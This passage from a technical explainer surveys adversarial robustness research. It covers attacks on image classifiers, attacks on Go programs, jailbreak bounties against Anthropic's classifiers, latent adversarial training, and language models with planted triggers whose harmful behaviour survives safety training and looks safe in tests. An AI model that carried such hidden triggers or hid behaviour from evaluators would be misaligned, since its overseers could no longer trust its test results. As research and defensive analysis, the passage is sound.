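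Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on how robust networks compare with people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched a participant's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

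The first of those figures is less striking than it looks, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the average over the pair has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were a kind of rare input, since they were odd but people could still tell what they showed. Training these classifiers to withstand small changes to ordinary photographs had not made them classify unusual pictures as people do.

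## Does the robustness extend to attacks that were not trained on?

Adversarial training usually prepares a sign reader for one kind of change, such as a small adjustment to every pixel, and its robust accuracy measures how well it withstands that kind. An attacker may instead add a few snowflakes or bend the picture slightly. To test whether the robustness carries over, researchers train a model against one threat model (the source) and measure its accuracy under another that was not used in training (the target). Attacks from the target threat model are called unforeseen attacks.

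### Snow, wood grain and other new attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a standard test of this kind, ImageNet-UA, for *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the paper to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack is a function A that alters an image x according to a list of numbers δ:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the snow attack, δ sets the brightness of individual snowflakes. Other attacks overlay wood grain, warp the picture, or change the compressed form in which JPEG files store it. The attacker searches for the most harmful δ with PGD, as in an ordinary attack, but the budget limits δ instead of the change to each pixel. Kang and colleagues found that light snow with flakes chosen by this search causes more errors than heavy random snow.

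The main score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under eight of the attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues used a medium strength and ran a study with people to check that the images still showed the same objects. Their 2023 results on ImageNet included:

| Model | Clean | l-infinity attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
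| ResNet-50, l2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Some robustness carries over to attacks that were not trained on. L-infinity training raised the ResNet-50's score on these attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%, but that is only about a quarter of its accuracy under the attack it trained on. DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images and had no adversarial training, scored highest of all.

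For ResNet-50, the whole advantage of l2 training over l-infinity training came from one attack, JPEG. Under that attack, the l2-trained model was right 39.7% of the time and the l-infinity-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the two averaged 10.2% and 10.4%. These scores suggest a narrower conclusion than that of Kaufmann and colleagues, who recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline.

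Training against larger perturbations can even reduce robustness to attacks not used in training. Kang and colleagues scored models on a scale where 100 means a model is as robust to an attack as the best models trained against it. When they raised the l-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against l-infinity attacks rose from 72 to 89, but the average over six unforeseen attacks fell from 42 to 38. Past a certain point, the network seems to adapt to the particular attack used in training.

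Average accuracy over several attacks also overstates a model's robustness if the attacker can choose among them. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only on l-infinity changes against twelve attacks. Its accuracy averaged 48.7%, and ranged from 76% under an attack that imitates a glitching screen to 6% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of place. If the attacker can use whichever of the twelve works best on each image, accuracy falls to 1.3%, and there is no reason to think that these twelve are the only possible attacks.

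### Limiting how far the features can move

In 2022, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out a condition under which robustness must carry over. They treat the network as a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h under a threat model N measures how far apart two allowed versions of the same image can end up:

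V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here N(x) is the set of altered versions of x that N allows. If the target T allows everything that the source S allows, and more, then:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models. The constant σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. If the new attack can't change the features much, the loss can't rise much either.

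A developer can't measure the target variation, V(h, T), because she doesn't know T. She can measure the source variation, V(h, S), so she needs a limit on V(h, T) based on V(h, S). Dai and colleagues proved that V(h, T) is at most a constant multiple of V(h, S) when h is linear and both threat models use norms. For deep networks, they had to estimate the ratio from 315 saved versions of their trained networks. When the source had an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and the target had one of 16/255, the target variation was at most 1.7 times the source variation. When the source had an l2 budget of 0.5 and the target also included l-infinity changes of 8/255, the target variation was up to 16 times the source variation.

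If ρ · σ = 1 and the source variation is 0.5, then with a ratio of 1.7 the new attack can raise the average loss by at most about 0.9. With a ratio of 16, the limit is 8, which is enough to cut the probability of the right answer from nearly 100% to 0.03%. The bound is therefore useful only when the unforeseen attack is fairly similar to the one used in training. The researchers say the bound may be quite loose, and they don't know whether a rule of this kind holds for neural networks in general.

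The bound does suggest a way to train. Variation regularisation adds the source variation to the usual training loss:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

At each step, PGD searches for the two altered versions whose features lie furthest apart, and training pulls them together. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 from 2.5% to 12.6% under the worst of several attacks, which included StAdv and attacks with larger budgets. Its clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. An l2-trained network gained slightly more (0.3% to 11.8%) and lost only 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Accuracy under the training attack hardly changed in either case, so testing only that attack would have missed the improvement and shown only the drop in clean accuracy.

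Another approach is to train against a broader range of changes. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training in 2021. Its budget limits the difference between the original and altered images as measured by a second network, which stands in for how different they look to a person. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way was right on 27.8% of images under the worst of four attacks (l-infinity, l2, StAdv and a recolouring attack), though its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. It resisted these attacks partly because the perceptual budget already covers many of the changes they make. A strong attack based on the same perceptual measure, with half the budget used in training, still reduced its accuracy to 9.8%.

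Dai and colleagues then halved the training budget and added their regulariser. The resulting network had 85.1% clean accuracy, 24.9% accuracy under the worst of the four attacks and 29.7% under the perceptual one. That is a much better trade-off, but its 31.4% accuracy under l-infinity attacks is well below the roughly 50% that networks trained only on those attacks achieve.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele train a model to have low confidence on attacked images, then reject any input on which its confidence is low. An attack that was not used in training may then lead to a rejection instead of an error. This suits a spam filter that can pass doubtful messages to a person, but a self-driving car approaching a junction must still act when the model rejects an input.

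### Training on more attacks, together or in turn

Once a new attack is known, a developer can train against it. In their 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on l2 changes, then trained it further on each of three other attacks in turn. The table shows its accuracy after each stage when the extra training used only the newest attack:

| Newest attack | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | Recolouring | Worst of the four |
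|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| l-infinity | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Training on StAdv worked, but most of the benefit was gone after the next update. After training on all four attacks, the network was nearly as easy to fool as at the start.

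Two changes prevented most of this forgetting. The network kept training on the old attacks, with those that had the highest recent loss chosen more often, and a penalty was added on the distance between its scores for the clean image and for the attacked one. With both changes, training took 27 hours, and the network ended with 34.9% accuracy under the worst of the four attacks and 87.6% on clean images. Training a new network on all four attacks, always using the most harmful one, raised the worst-attack accuracy to 37.4% but took 61 hours. Picking one of the four at random took 13 hours and gave 30.8%.

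The continual method is therefore worth using mainly when attacks arrive one at a time. Dai and colleagues report that each update is more than three times as fast as retraining, but training from scratch gave better results on the two other datasets they tried.

Continuing to train on the old attacks contributed more than the penalty. It gave 29.4% accuracy under the worst of the four attacks when used alone, compared with 19.2% for the penalty alone. But the penalty helped a great deal against attacks that the network had not yet been trained on. A network trained only on l2 changes reached 31.3% under the worst of the four with the penalty, compared with 1.2% without it. Against the wider set of twelve attacks, however, none of the penalties tested raised worst-case accuracy above 9%.

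Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a network trained on several norms at once, using a method by Madaan and colleagues that learns which noise to add. On the CIFAR-10 version of their test, they report a UA2 of 51.1% for this network, compared with 21.4% for the best single-norm network. The size of this gain is doubtful, because the same paper elsewhere reports 45.8% for a network trained only on l2 changes, and 51.5% for one trained on l-infinity changes with a thousand times as much (generated) data.

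Training on one attack can change a network's robustness to others, and the effect depends on which attack is trained on. *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation. The researchers took an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network, trained it briefly on each of eleven attacks in sequence, and recorded the effect on its robustness to all eleven. Training on norm-limited changes helped against most attacks that imitate weather or distortion, but training on those attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited changes, and overall the losses outweighed the gains.

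Their method treats the choice of the next attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machine to play. Each attack earns a reward for how fast the network is improving against it, plus or minus its apparent effect on robustness to the others:

reward for attack v = −(recent slope of log loss under v) · weight + (estimated effect on the other attacks)

The program favours attacks with high rewards but continues to use the rest. The researchers report better overall robustness with high clean accuracy. However, the attacks are unforeseen only to the original network, because the later training includes them. Results like these show that developers can repair a model efficiently after learning of an attack, but not how well the repaired model would withstand a new one.

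### Repair and defeat in Go

The best-documented case of repeated attack and repair comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it does not play Go well. Its most effective trick is to let KataGo build a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring before KataGo responds to the threat. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

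Such a position is legal, but it is a rare input because KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself and strong players seldom produce it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, alternating many rounds of training the attacker and the defender, and replacing the network with one of a different architecture. Some of these protected against the existing attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the reliable new attacks also worked by capturing a ring.

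This is stronger evidence than the image experiments in one respect, because a lost game of Go is plainly a failure, whereas people can argue about whether altering a photograph has changed the right answer. The training did not protect even against other versions of the same trap, although Go should be an easy case because its rules are fixed and the defender is extremely strong on average. The attackers did have an advantage, since they could practise for as long as they liked against a defender that could not change during the attack.

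### Fog, colour and other natural changes

For a car's sign reader, robustness to weather matters more than robustness to another attacker. Yin, Lopes and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that adversarial training helps with corruptions that alter fine detail, such as noise, but hurts with those that alter the image broadly, such as fog and reduced contrast. This is roughly what one would expect, because training with a small l-infinity budget mostly teaches a network to ignore fine detail. Adversarially training the sign reader could therefore make it less reliable in a foggy region.

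A model that does well in random bad weather won't necessarily do well in the worst possible weather either. Kaufmann and colleagues found that models' scores on ImageNet-C, a set of simulated corruptions, tracked their accuracy under random versions of the new attacks. When they chose the snowflakes with PGD instead of at random, the pattern of results looked more like that of norm-limited attacks.

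Combining data augmentation with adversarial training seems to improve both the UA2 score and clean accuracy, which few methods in this area do. PixMix augments training photographs by blending them with complex patterns such as fractals. On CIFAR-10, PixMix alone gave a UA2 score of 15.0%, l-infinity training at 4/255 alone gave 37.3%, and the two together gave 45.1%. Clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher with the combination than with l-infinity training alone.

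Larger models also help, and probably more than larger datasets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 models, most of them without adversarial training, on six kinds of alteration. These included ImageNet-C, the art and cartoons of ImageNet-R, colour changes and geometric patterns laid over the picture. When the researchers added the number of parameters to their fit, it became:

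attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

On this estimate, ten times the data gives an improvement of only about half a point, down from 3.2 points in the fit to data alone, while a model ten times larger gives 12.5 points. The split between the two is uncertain because model size and data tended to grow together. Data quality may matter too. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images, while the models closest to it were trained on about 155 times as many.

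In the same study, researchers further trained three ResNet-50 networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent coloured patterns. The networks then coped with new shapes and rotated patterns, but not with new colours. The six human participants stayed above 93% accuracy even at the heaviest setting tested. The networks appear to have learned to recognise objects behind patterns in particular colours, but not behind obstructions in general. A network trained to read road signs partly covered by white snow might have similar trouble with brown slush.

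### A geometric explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason why new attacks keep working. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images to which a network assigns that class a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting "cats" look like noise to a person.

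They then estimate how many dimensions the set has, meaning roughly in how many independent directions its images vary. Each image has 3,072 values, so that is the maximum. They use two measures, which give very different numbers and should not be mixed:

| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
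| Accepted by the most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

The participation ratio counts the directions that carry most of the variation, and the other estimate uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. By either measure, the network accepts a much larger range of images than the photographs cover. The same holds for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The set of images it matched to a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

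A simple calculation shows why this could make a network easy to fool. Suppose that a set fixes some of the 3,072 values and leaves the other d free. To move a random image into the set, an attacker has to correct only the fixed values. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so:

squared distance to the set ≈ (3,072 − d)/6

This is about 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060. An l-infinity attack at 8/255 can cover a squared distance of up to 3. Salvatore and colleagues derive a similar formula for ellipsoids, with an extra term for the ellipsoid's limited size. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. If this picture is right, adversarial training against one kind of change blocks only some of the many routes into the wrong set.

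If the hypothesis is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have sets of lower dimension, and random images should lie further from sets of lower dimension. Both predictions held clearly in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, which ranged from having no robustness to being among the best available. Some of the sampled images looked like a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only for the most robust networks and only for their lowest-dimensional classes.

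These results are still correlations. The causal argument applies only to the ellipsoids, and the study did not lower a network's dimension directly to see whether its robustness improved. The way the measurements were made could also produce part of the pattern. If the search has to change a noise image only slightly to make the network confident, the sampled images stay nearly random and so vary in nearly every direction. A short distance and a high participation ratio are then largely the same finding. The 90% threshold is also far above the usual confidence of robust networks, which is 60% to 70% even on photographs they classify correctly, so their sets may be smaller partly because these networks are less confident in general.

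The comparison with people is also rough, because Salvatore and colleagues measured natural photographs, but people also recognise dogs in drawings, cartoons and noisy pictures. This probably can't account for a gap of two orders of magnitude, though nobody has measured the full set of images that a person would accept as dogs.

Reznik and colleagues compared networks with people directly, in the experiment with generated pictures on which robust classifiers disagree. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices no more often when people were unanimous, agreeing with them 45% to 55% of the time. Among the 17 other robust classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. This doesn't contradict the trend that Salvatore and colleagues found, because their networks covered a much wider range of robustness and even the best remained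 far from natural images. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only close to natural photographs, and don't expect further gains in l-infinity robustness to bring its categories closer to people's. They suggest trying classifiers that also learn what the images of each class look like, which did better on small images in earlier work. Nobody has yet tested whether such classifiers agree with people more often on ImageNet.

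## What happened when language models were trained against rare failures?

An attacker who alters a photograph of a stop sign has to keep the changes small, and anyone can measure their size. Text has no agreed measure of this kind. Counting changed words doesn't show whether the right answer has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Safety tests of language models therefore often let the attacker write anything.

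It is also harder to tell whether a language model has failed. A slightly altered image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so the tester can reuse the old label. But when a language model writes a new text, a person or an automatic judge has to decide whether it counts as a failure. People disagree, and automatic judges make mistakes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge whether attacks had worked. After checking by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful might have failed.

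### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made an early attempt to remove a language model's rare failures by adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe a program that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, which must never add an injury to any character. The researchers chose this rule as a harmless stand-in for situations where a single failure would be catastrophic.

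One model wrote the sentences, and a second, a classifier with 304 million parameters, scored how likely each one was to describe an injury. The program discarded any sentence with too high a score and tried again. The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction. They then collected attacks in three rounds, retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
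2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with an editing tool that suggested changes of wording, which gave another 4,904.

Other people then labelled the passages and judged only 46% of the first set to be injurious, although the contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed were injurious. Many cases are borderline even under a simple rule about injuries.

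The researchers set a far stricter threshold than 5% for the finished filter. They looked for the lowest threshold at which readers still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones, and arrived at 0.18%. At that setting, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this did little damage because the program could write another sentence.

The researchers measured robustness by how long contractors needed to find a new failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

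| Minutes per failure found | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without it | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training clearly made the classifier harder to fool, but a contractor with the tool could still fool it in under half an hour. The training data included both kinds of attack, so neither row measures robustness to a new kind of attack.

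The researchers then tested the classifier on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. It missed 2 of these, or 0.08%. With two failures in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 6.3/n, so the classifier could miss as many as 0.26% of injurious passages, or 1 in 390. Readers see only the passages it accepts, about 73,700 in this test, and the upper limit on the injurious share of those is about 1 in 12,000. At that limit, a service that published a million accepted passages a day would publish about 85 injurious ones.

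Before adversarial training, the classifier had also missed 2 of the 2,447 passages. The test therefore provides no evidence that adversarial training made ordinary failures rarer, and it was probably too small to do so. A classifier that misses two passages on average in a test of this size will miss none about 14% of the time, so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence of improvement.

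### The team's second assessment

The Redwood researchers later said their first public account of the project had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system in which no one could find a failure, but the random failure rate had not fallen and some of the remaining failures were blatant. After about 40 minutes with the editing tool, one team member produced a sentence that plainly described a violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

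They also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attack data. If it had only learned to flag contractors' rewrites more readily, contractors would take longer to fool it with new rewrites, but it would do no better on ordinary stories. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a real improvement too small for the random test to detect.

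The researchers attributed the result partly to their own choices. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, which were the easiest way to get a low score, so the classifier saw few blatant injuries among the attacks. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. For these reasons, the team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work, but it did conclude that high robustness would be hard to achieve.

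### Changing activations instead of words

Adversarial training is difficult with text, because there is no small step from one word to the next for a gradient method to take. Latent adversarial training avoids the problem by altering the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing an input. If f stands for the model's earlier layers and g for the rest, the training objective is:

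min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is the usual formula for adversarial training, except that the change δ applies to the activations f(x) instead of the input x. Since activations vary continuously, PGD can search for the worst change. Many different inputs may lead to a failure through similar activations, so training against one change to the activations could protect against inputs that nobody has found. But some changes correspond to no possible input, and training against them may be wasted effort.

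In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested latent adversarial training on failures absent from training. They trained many versions of each model with different limits on perturbation size, then compared the best trade-offs between performance on unmodified inputs and performance under attack. On ImageNet, they used 18 attacks from ImageNet-UA, including snow and wood grain. By their summary measure, latent adversarial training improved the trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the saved versions from ordinary adversarial training had become less robust to these attacks.

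The gain on text was much smaller. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's original stories and tested it on Redwood's human-written attacks. Latent training improved the trade-off only 1.1% more than adversarial training on the numerical representations of words. The researchers also tried altering several layers and chose one that gave high clean and robust performance. A developer could not test layers against an unknown failure, so even these gains may be somewhat overstated.

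Sheshadri and colleagues searched for the internal change that makes a harmful answer most likely, rather than any change that raises the loss, and trained the model to refuse despite it. They tested Llama-3-8B with five kinds of automated jailbreak. The highest success rate among the five was 48.8% on the original model, 14.3% after training on refusals alone, and 6.8% after training that also altered activations and word representations. The model trained with these alterations scored 61.3% on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.9% for the model trained on refusals alone.

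None of the five attacks appeared in the training, so the result is fairly good evidence that the robustness extends beyond the training data. However, the researchers could still get round the model's refusals by hand, so the robustness does not extend to everything.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) goes further and leaves harmful requests out of the training data, using 66 statements about personality traits instead. The method searches for internal changes that would make the model respond out of character, then trains the model to stay in character despite them. The harmful requests in the later tests are therefore all of kinds absent from training.

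### Behaviour planted behind a trigger

Some failures occur only when a trigger is present, such as a particular word or circumstance. If the trigger is rare, random testing will almost never reveal the failure. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to fail in this way, including one that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the planted behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This is probably because the trainers' attacks resembled the trigger without matching it. Correcting the model on these attacks taught it not to produce the behaviour in response to similar prompts, but left its response to the real trigger unchanged.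 The model would then look safer in tests but remain just as dangerous in use. The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises when nobody plants it.

Casper and colleagues also found that, under some settings, further training entrenched a language model's responses to eight planted triggers, whether it used ordinary adversarial changes, latent ones or random noise. Latent training removed the triggers more effectively with one dataset, while ordinary adversarial training removed the same triggers more effectively with another.

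Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with the targeted method. They took five models in which another team had planted a trigger phrase that made the model give harmful answers, and trained them to prefer harmless answers without using the phrase. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The results for four of the models were:

| Trigger present: before training | Trigger present: ordinary training | Trigger present: latent training added | No trigger: latent training added |
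|---|---|---|---|
| −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, ordinary training strengthened the planted behaviour. Adding latent training helped in every case, a large improvement over the 2024 result. But the trigger still lowered the scores in the table, by almost four points in the third row, so the behaviour was not fully removed.

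Sheshadri and colleagues seem premature in suggesting that their method solves the problem Hubinger's team found. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and did not test Hubinger's. The method also requires a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour, which in this case came from a collection of harmful text. A developer who doesn't suspect that her model writes insecure code in certain years would have no reason to train against that behaviour.

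Another of their experiments suggests that training often suppresses an ability without erasing it. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them for up to 20 steps on just two examples of the forgotten material. With existing forgetting methods, the retraining recovered 75% of the lost test performance on average, and it still recovered 60% when latent training was added to those methods.

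### Filters trained on generated attacks

Like Redwood, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses separate classifiers to block harmful text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. A language model writes examples for each entry, and the researchers add translated and reworded versions as well as machine-generated attacks. They can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new training data, which is much faster than hiring contractors to write attacks.

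Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

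The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. In automated tests on attacks held out from training, this version refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute. The 4,700 hours of human testing covered only the prototype. Anthropic's later summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

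Adaptive attacks have lowered the scores first claimed for many defences. In this case, Anthropic did the further testing of its own defence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two classes of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately. They replaced it with a classifier that checks each answer together with its prompt, then reduced the compute needed in two stages. In the final system, a probe that uses very little compute monitors the model's activations during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier.

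The table counts an attack as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Computing cost of the safeguards | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
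| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new design clearly reduces the extra computing required, which Anthropic puts at about 1% in total for the final system. The design explains less of the drop in refusals than it seems to, because the rebuilt first-generation system in this comparison already refused only 0.073% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original.

The evidence that the final system is more robust than the first is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The attempts were also not a fixed test, because the questions and bounties changed between some rounds and attackers learn as they go. No single attack in the bounty programme got detailed answers to all eight questions from the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme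 found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Redwood could tolerate a filter that rejected a quarter of harmless passages because its program could always generate another sentence. A public chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be close to useless, so Anthropic has to set a looser threshold and accept a greater risk of missing harmful content.

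### What NIST's proof shows about fixed safeguards

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The theorem in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is narrower than that. It concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. It assumes unlimited computing and prompts of any length. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a version by Gregory Chaitin:

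1. Take a forbidden prompt x and a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true for some x.
3. Suppose that the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found such a pair, and output x.
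4. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It outputs x and is far shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement.

So for large n, the checker can never verify that a particular forbidden prompt requires a program longer than n bits. This doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. A filter can block every prompt containing a certain word without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs each one. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the theorem is about prompts that the safeguard already stops. And a filter that refuses every prompt, though useless in practice, is finite and lets no attack through.

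A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. It assumes that the system has every program that outputs strings up to that length. Here n can't grow without limit, because a fairly short program can print any prompt of limited length. The theorem still concerns the lengths of programs, and it has the same gap between what a checker can prove and what a filter can block.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a result closer to NIST's conclusion, but for a different task, examining an AI-written program's code to decide whether to let it run. A program could search for a solution to a puzzle and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Rules that approved every safe program and no unsafe one, with evidence that a machine could check, would therefore settle whether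 each such puzzle has a solution. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible. The result assumes that programs can run for ever. With a time limit, every program can be checked, but for some programs the check takes about as long as running them to the limit.

Pérez-Acle notes that this is a worst-case result, which gives no probability of harm and does not show that deployed systems fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to cause it and was not typical of the rest. A gatekeeper can also avoid the difficulty by refusing some safe programs, if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Redwood's strict threshold was a similar compromise, but there was no proof that the accepted sentences were safe.

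NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. The agency recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the safeguards, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Anthropic's experience with its first generation of classifiers supports this advice at least as well as the theorem does. Vassilev's stated goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The one serious failure that testers found in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to discover, which would deter a casual user but probably not a well-funded group.

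## How can a network be proved stable around an input?

Formal verification can prove that a network is stable around an input, which attacks alone can't do. It calculates a limit on how far the network's output can move when the input changes within the budget. If the answer stays the same even at the lowest score within that limit, no attack within the budget can succeed.

### Bounds worked by hand

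Take a toy sign reader with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which answers "stop sign" when its score is positive. Its two hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

difference unit: d = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

sum unit: s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

score = s − d − 0.5

For the input (0.6, 0.4), d is 0.2, s is 1.0 and the score is 0.3, so the answer is "stop sign". Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1. Interval bound propagation works through the network one stage at a time, calculating the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

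1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and so does d.
3. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does s.
4. The score is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

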